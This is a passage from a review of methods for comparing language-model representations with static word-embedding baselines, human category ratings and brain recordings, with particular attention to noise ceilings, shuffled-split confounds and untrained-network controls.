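before any training. Since language models also split words into fragments, spelling could raise the 0.20. It isn't always a nuisance, because related words often share parts. When Bojanowski and colleagues looked for the pieces that most affect a word's vector, they found *Auto* and *Fahrer* in the German *Autofahrer* (car driver). Repeating the comparison with a file trained without subwords would show how much of the score comes from spelling.

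Differences in training text lower the FastText baseline. Wendlandt and colleagues modelled the agreement between embeddings for 2,521 words, using seven collections of text and three algorithms. Two embeddings agreed more on a word's neighbours when they were trained on text from the same domain or with the same algorithm. FastText was trained on Common Crawl and Wikipedia, while the eight language models were trained on other mixtures of text. A static embedding trained on a model's own data would probably match that model better, which would reduce the apparent lead of forced choice over the baseline.

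Averaging hidden states over 50 sentences reduced their correlation with FastText from 0.21 to 0.15, even though a static vector also summarises many contexts. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that the sentences mix a word's senses and topics. Each noun also has its own 50 sentences, which add differences between words that a shared prompt does not. The layer that best matches forced choice also shifts, from about 30% of the network's depth with a single prompt to about 72% with averaged sentences. A claim about one layer therefore needs a static score computed for the same layer with the same extraction method.

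Mean-centring matters even though a correlation ignores any constant added to all similarities. Write two hidden states as μ + a and μ + b, where μ is the shared vector. Their dot product is

$$\|\mu\|^2+\mu\cdot a+\mu\cdot b+a\cdot b$$

Only the last term depends on how the two words relate to each other. The middle terms make some words similar to everything, and subtracting μ removes these terms. In the regression, centring raised the baseline's R² from 0.493 to 0.569 and increased the gain from forced choice more than fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. The paper describes centring only for hidden states, so centring the FastText vectors might raise FastText's 0.20.

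A language model can score below static embeddings if its vectors are extracted poorly. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) gave models isolated words without a prompt and took the final hidden state as each word's vector. The table shows how many analogies could be solved by arithmetic on these vectors.

| Vectors | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 41% |
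| Google PaLM 2 Gecko | 40% |
| GloVe | 35% |
| Word2Vec | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% |
| OpenELM 3B | 2% |

The two models at the top are embedding models, built to produce vectors for comparison. The abstract's claim that language models do better on analogies is true of these two, but the ordinary language models score far below word vectors from 2013 and 2014. GloVe and Word2Vec had a slight advantage because they covered only 50,000 to 60,000 of the 80,000 candidate words, which left fewer wrong answers. The larger problem is that an ordinary model's final layer serves to predict the next token, and a single word without context provides little information for that prediction. The 5% for Llama 3 applies to this way of extracting vectors, and a different layer or prompt could give a very different result.

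## Human judgements and brain recordings

Researchers also use a language model's vectors to predict human ratings of words, or the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. They often take a good prediction as a sign that the model organises language as people do. Like any decoding score, the accuracy of these predictions needs to be compared with a baseline, and also with an upper limit, because human data are noisy.

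### The noise ceiling

Suppose a brain region's response to a sentence is the sum of a part that depends on the sentence, with variance σ_s², and random noise, with variance σ_e². A model that predicts the first part perfectly still cannot predict the noise, so its correlation with the measured response is at most

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

This limit is the noise ceiling. If the sentence accounts for 16% of the variance, the ceiling is 0.40.

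Researchers cannot observe a brain response without noise, so they estimate the noise ceiling from agreement between people. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) predict one participant's brain activity from everyone else's, extrapolate to an infinitely large group, and divide the model's correlation by the resulting estimate.

If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.40, a model that scores 0.30 reaches 75% of it, but this is less impressive when a baseline that scores 0.20 reaches 50%. Squaring these ratios gives the shares of explainable variance, which are 56% for the model and 25% for the baseline. The model and the baseline could still predict different parts of the response, so measuring their overlap requires a regression that contains both.

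A ceiling based on agreement between people includes everything their responses share, whether or not it relates to language. If everyone's brain activity rises over the first minute of a story, this rise helps predict one person's activity from another's, and a model that tracks only elapsed time can reach part of the ceiling.

### Ratings of size and danger from static vectors

Static vectors can predict more about human judgements than overall similarity. In *Semantic projection* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2022, Grand and colleagues drew a line from the vector for *small* to the vector for *big* and measured how far along it other words fall:

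$$\text{size}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(\text{big}-\text{small})}{\|\text{big}-\text{small}\|}$$

Suppose *small* is (1, 2), *big* is (4, 2), *mouse* is (1, 5) and *elephant* is (4, 5). The cosine between *mouse* and *elephant* is high (0.89) because both are animals, but their positions on the line from *small* to *big* are 1 and 4. Lines from *safe* to *dangerous* and from *dumb* to *smart* work the same way.

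These projections recovered human ratings across a range of object categories and properties, so word co-occurrence contains a good deal of common knowledge about objects. Finding a direction in a language model that predicts ratings of danger is therefore not enough alone to show that the model represents more than co-occurrence information.

### Human categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) included static baselines in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They compared more than 40 models, of up to 72 billion parameters, against three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s. The datasets cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

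The researchers tested typicality by correlating human ratings with the cosine between each item and its category name. The table shows results for static vectors and for the input embeddings of several models.

| Vectors | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
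| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec beats every other model on the two larger datasets. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, scores highest on the smallest, but that dataset's 48 items are too few to rank models reliably.

The table is weak evidence for Shani and colleagues' conclusion that language models miss the fine structure of human concepts. Word2Vec's training directly rewards useful dot products between words, while a language model's input embeddings only have to be useful to the layers above them. Llama's tokenizer also splits these items into an average of 2.2 tokens each. The correlations were even lower for hidden states, but the researchers took those from the layer that best separated the categories, and another layer might reflect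 typicality better.

They also sorted the items into clusters and measured agreement with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, and Word2Vec and GloVe rivalled the best layers of much larger models. The exact scores are uncertain, however, because the appendix gives at most 0.29 for input embeddings on the individual datasets and lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative.

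The paper's best-known claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Its measure adds the number of bits needed to describe the clusters to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The researchers found the models' clusters with k-means, an algorithm that minimises this same distance. If they measured the human categories in the same vectors, the k-means clusters would almost always score better, and they would probably score better with random vectors too. Repeating the comparison with a random embedding would be an easy way to check this.

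Fitting the vectors to human judgements first, as many studies do, adds another difficulty, because the best-fitting model may not be the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among objects. They then generated artificial choices from each fitted model and tested which model predicted them best. It was not always the model that had generated them.

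### Brain scores and shuffled sentences

In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Untrained networks did surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer architecture itself may make a network's computations more brain-like.

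The 100% figure is based on recordings of people reading short passages in a functional MRI scanner, with one scan per sentence. One experiment used 384 sentences and the other used 243. Schrimpf and colleagues randomly assigned sentences to training and test sets, so the training set usually included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring scans are similar regardless of what the sentences mean.

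Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that uses only this resemblance. It gives every sentence its own dimension, then blurs the vectors within each passage, so that they are similar within a passage and perpendicular between passages. The vectors contain no information about words. With shuffled sentences, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

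When whole passages are held out, the baseline scores zero by design, and GPT2-XL's score falls but stays above zero. The ranking of its layers also nearly reverses. The early and late layers score best with shuffled sentences, but the middle layers score best with held-out passages. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the same group's analysis to 45 models and held out whole passages, sentences or stories in all three sets of recordings. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was then no longer significant among contextual models alone. It depended on including static word embeddings, which are poor at both. However, the researchers found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other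 recordings.

### Why untrained networks predict brain activity

Untrained models still score above zero when whole passages are held out. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out entire topics, and untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. These scores are correlations, so the untrained models explained closer to a quarter as much variance as the trained ones.

The architecture itself may be brain-like, perhaps because attention combines words over time as the brain does. Alternatively, an untrained network may do well on the test because of simple features that any such network passes along. Feghhi and colleagues identified two of these features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, and explained how an untrained GPT2-XL comes to encode them.

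An untrained GPT-2's sentence representations reflect length because of GELU, a function inside each layer. GELU turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, about 0.28 for standard normal inputs. When researchers sum the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, this positive average accumulates, so longer sentences get larger sums. The representations also reflect position because GPT-2 adds a vector to mark each place in the text. These vectors are random in an untrained network but the same for every passage, so the representations of all first sentences share a component.

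If the architecture does something more brain-like than passing along length and position, adding the untrained network to a regression that already contains those features should improve the fit. It did not do so in either experiment with untrained GPT2-XL. Length and position accounted for 98% of the variance that the network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other, and no individual location in the brain showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Hadidi and colleagues found the same in all three sets of recordings, where position and the number of words accounted for more than 98% of the explained variance.

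AlKhamissi and colleagues favour a version of the first reading. They broke untrained networks into components and found that networks that combine information across tokens predict brain activity better than those that use only the last token. In a single transformer layer, attention together with position vectors worked best. But even a plain average over the tokens beat the networks that used only the last one, and the second reading would also predict the benefit of position vectors. Holding out topics cannot separate the readings, because sentence length can vary in the same way within every topic. Their five sets of recordings include some beyond the three in the re-analysis, and in those the untrained score could still reflect something more. Isolated sentences of equal length would make a better test, since neither feature could then distinguish one sentence from another.

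A word's position in a sentence may also matter to the brain. In one of the three sets, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, activity rises in many places from word to word, and the original study linked this rise to the construction of meaning. A network that tracks position could therefore match a real part of comprehension. However, Hadidi and colleagues matched the activity equally well with nine numbers that encode that position, so the match isn't evidence for transformers in particular.

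In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) drew all the weights from a normal distribution instead of using the model's standard starting values, and the brain score fell to about zero. The architecture was unchanged, so architecture alone cannot account for a high brain score. Because "untrained" can describe quite different baselines, researchers need to say which one they used.

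The other finding is that training seems to improve scores in mostly different brain locations from those that untrained models predict best. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared the 10% of locations that untrained models predicted best with the 10% that gained most from training. The two sets overlapped by only 18%, while two random selections would overlap by 10%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the gain is the trained score minus the untrained one, and a location with a high untrained score has less room to gain.

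### What training adds

Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the trained GPT2-XL's score could be explained by simple features. They added features in order of complexity, starting with length and position, then static vectors, and finally vectors for word senses and for sentence structure. The first two columns show R², and the last two show the share of the variance explained by GPT2-XL that the features also explain.

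| Predictors | R², 384 sentences | R², 243 sentences | Share of GPT2-XL, 384 sentences | Share of GPT2-XL, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 | | |
| Length and position | 0.013 | 0.031 | 39% | 61% |
| Static vectors added | 0.025 | 0.040 | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses and sentence structure added | 0.027 | 0.043 | 90% | 98% |
| GPT2-XL added | 0.032 | 0.045 | | |

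Most of what GPT2-XL predicts in these recordings therefore requires no context. Replacing the static vectors with GloVe gave similar shares. Adding GPT2-XL to all the other features combined still raised R² by about a fifth in the first experiment and about a twentieth in the second.

The remaining advantage of context may be larger than these scores show. GPT2-XL has 1,600 dimensions and the larger experiment has 384 sentences, so the regression overfits easily, which hurts the model more than its simple competitors, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge. They also confirmed that static vectors score below contextual models on all three sets of recordings, though position and word counts alone do about as well as the contextual models on one set and beat them on another.

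Other work gives more direct evidence that context contributes. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) altered a pretrained model in two ways that together control for next-word prediction and information about single words. Part of the match with brain recordings remained, which the paper attributes partly to information that spans several words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models predict brain activity because they capture many features of language. Within a model, the representations that best predicted the next word predicted brain activity less well than others did.

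AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked the brain scores of eight Pythia models through training. The scores stayed at the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, climbed steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off for the rest of the 300 billion. Accuracy on grammar tests followed a similar course, while accuracy on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. The researchers conclude that the brain's language regions mainly encode linguistic structure. The timing fits the finding of He and colleagues that Pythia's hidden states reveal whether a subject is singular or plural after 512 training steps, or about 1 billion tokens. But anything else that rises early and then levels off would also track the brain score, and this could include word association, which the grammar tests do not measure.

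Researchers also disagree about whether larger models predict brain recordings better. Studies with longer, more natural stories often find that better or larger models do. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports this effect for size. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reliable effect of size when every model contributed the same number of units, 128 in most analyses. If the width of the hidden states varies between models, researchers cannot attribute the gain to better language processing.

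Some controls change the model's training data. In 2025, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reported that correlations with brain activity appear only for models trained on human language, and that they remain after dimensionality reduction. This rules out architecture or width alone as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out what static vectors capture, since they also come from human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither word predictability nor the effective number of dimensions in each layer reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. The paper concludes that brain scores are more robust, but less informative about shared mechanisms, than researchers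 had thought.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required each language model score to beat the best of at least eight controls, including random features with the same number of dimensions. None of the 414 comparisons succeeded. However, only 35 of the models' scores were positive, so the analysis had little to test. Taking the best of several noisy controls also sets a higher bar than any single control would.

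### Ratings that predict brain activity

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (June 2026), Hong, Shao and Feng used MEG to record the brain activity of one speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten properties, such as motion, emotion and animacy. The researchers used the ratings to model the speaker's brain activity, then used the result to predict the listeners' activity.

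Ratings from people and from all five models predicted the listeners' brain activity beyond what the sound of the speech explained, with no significant difference in overall success. The patterns behind their predictions varied, most clearly for animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues suggest that these properties depend on bodily and social experience that models trained on text lack.

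The researchers' main baseline replaces each word's rating with a random number and keeps the timing of the words. Beating this baseline shows that the ratings matter, but the random numbers also remove the difference between nouns and verbs, which real ratings of motion would largely preserve. A stricter baseline would shuffle the ratings separately among nouns and among verbs. To test the timing of the effects, the researchers used a second baseline that scrambles the speaker's brain signal but preserves its frequencies.

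The study does not include static word vectors, though they would be an unusually close match because people and models rated each word on its own. The ratings are in effect a static embedding with ten dimensions. Grand and colleagues' method could produce ratings of the same 766 words from GloVe or FastText. If these ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity as well as the language models' ratings did, word association would be enough to explain the models' success. If they also differed from people's ratings on emotion and animacy in the way the models' ratings did, the gap would probably come from learning from text in general.
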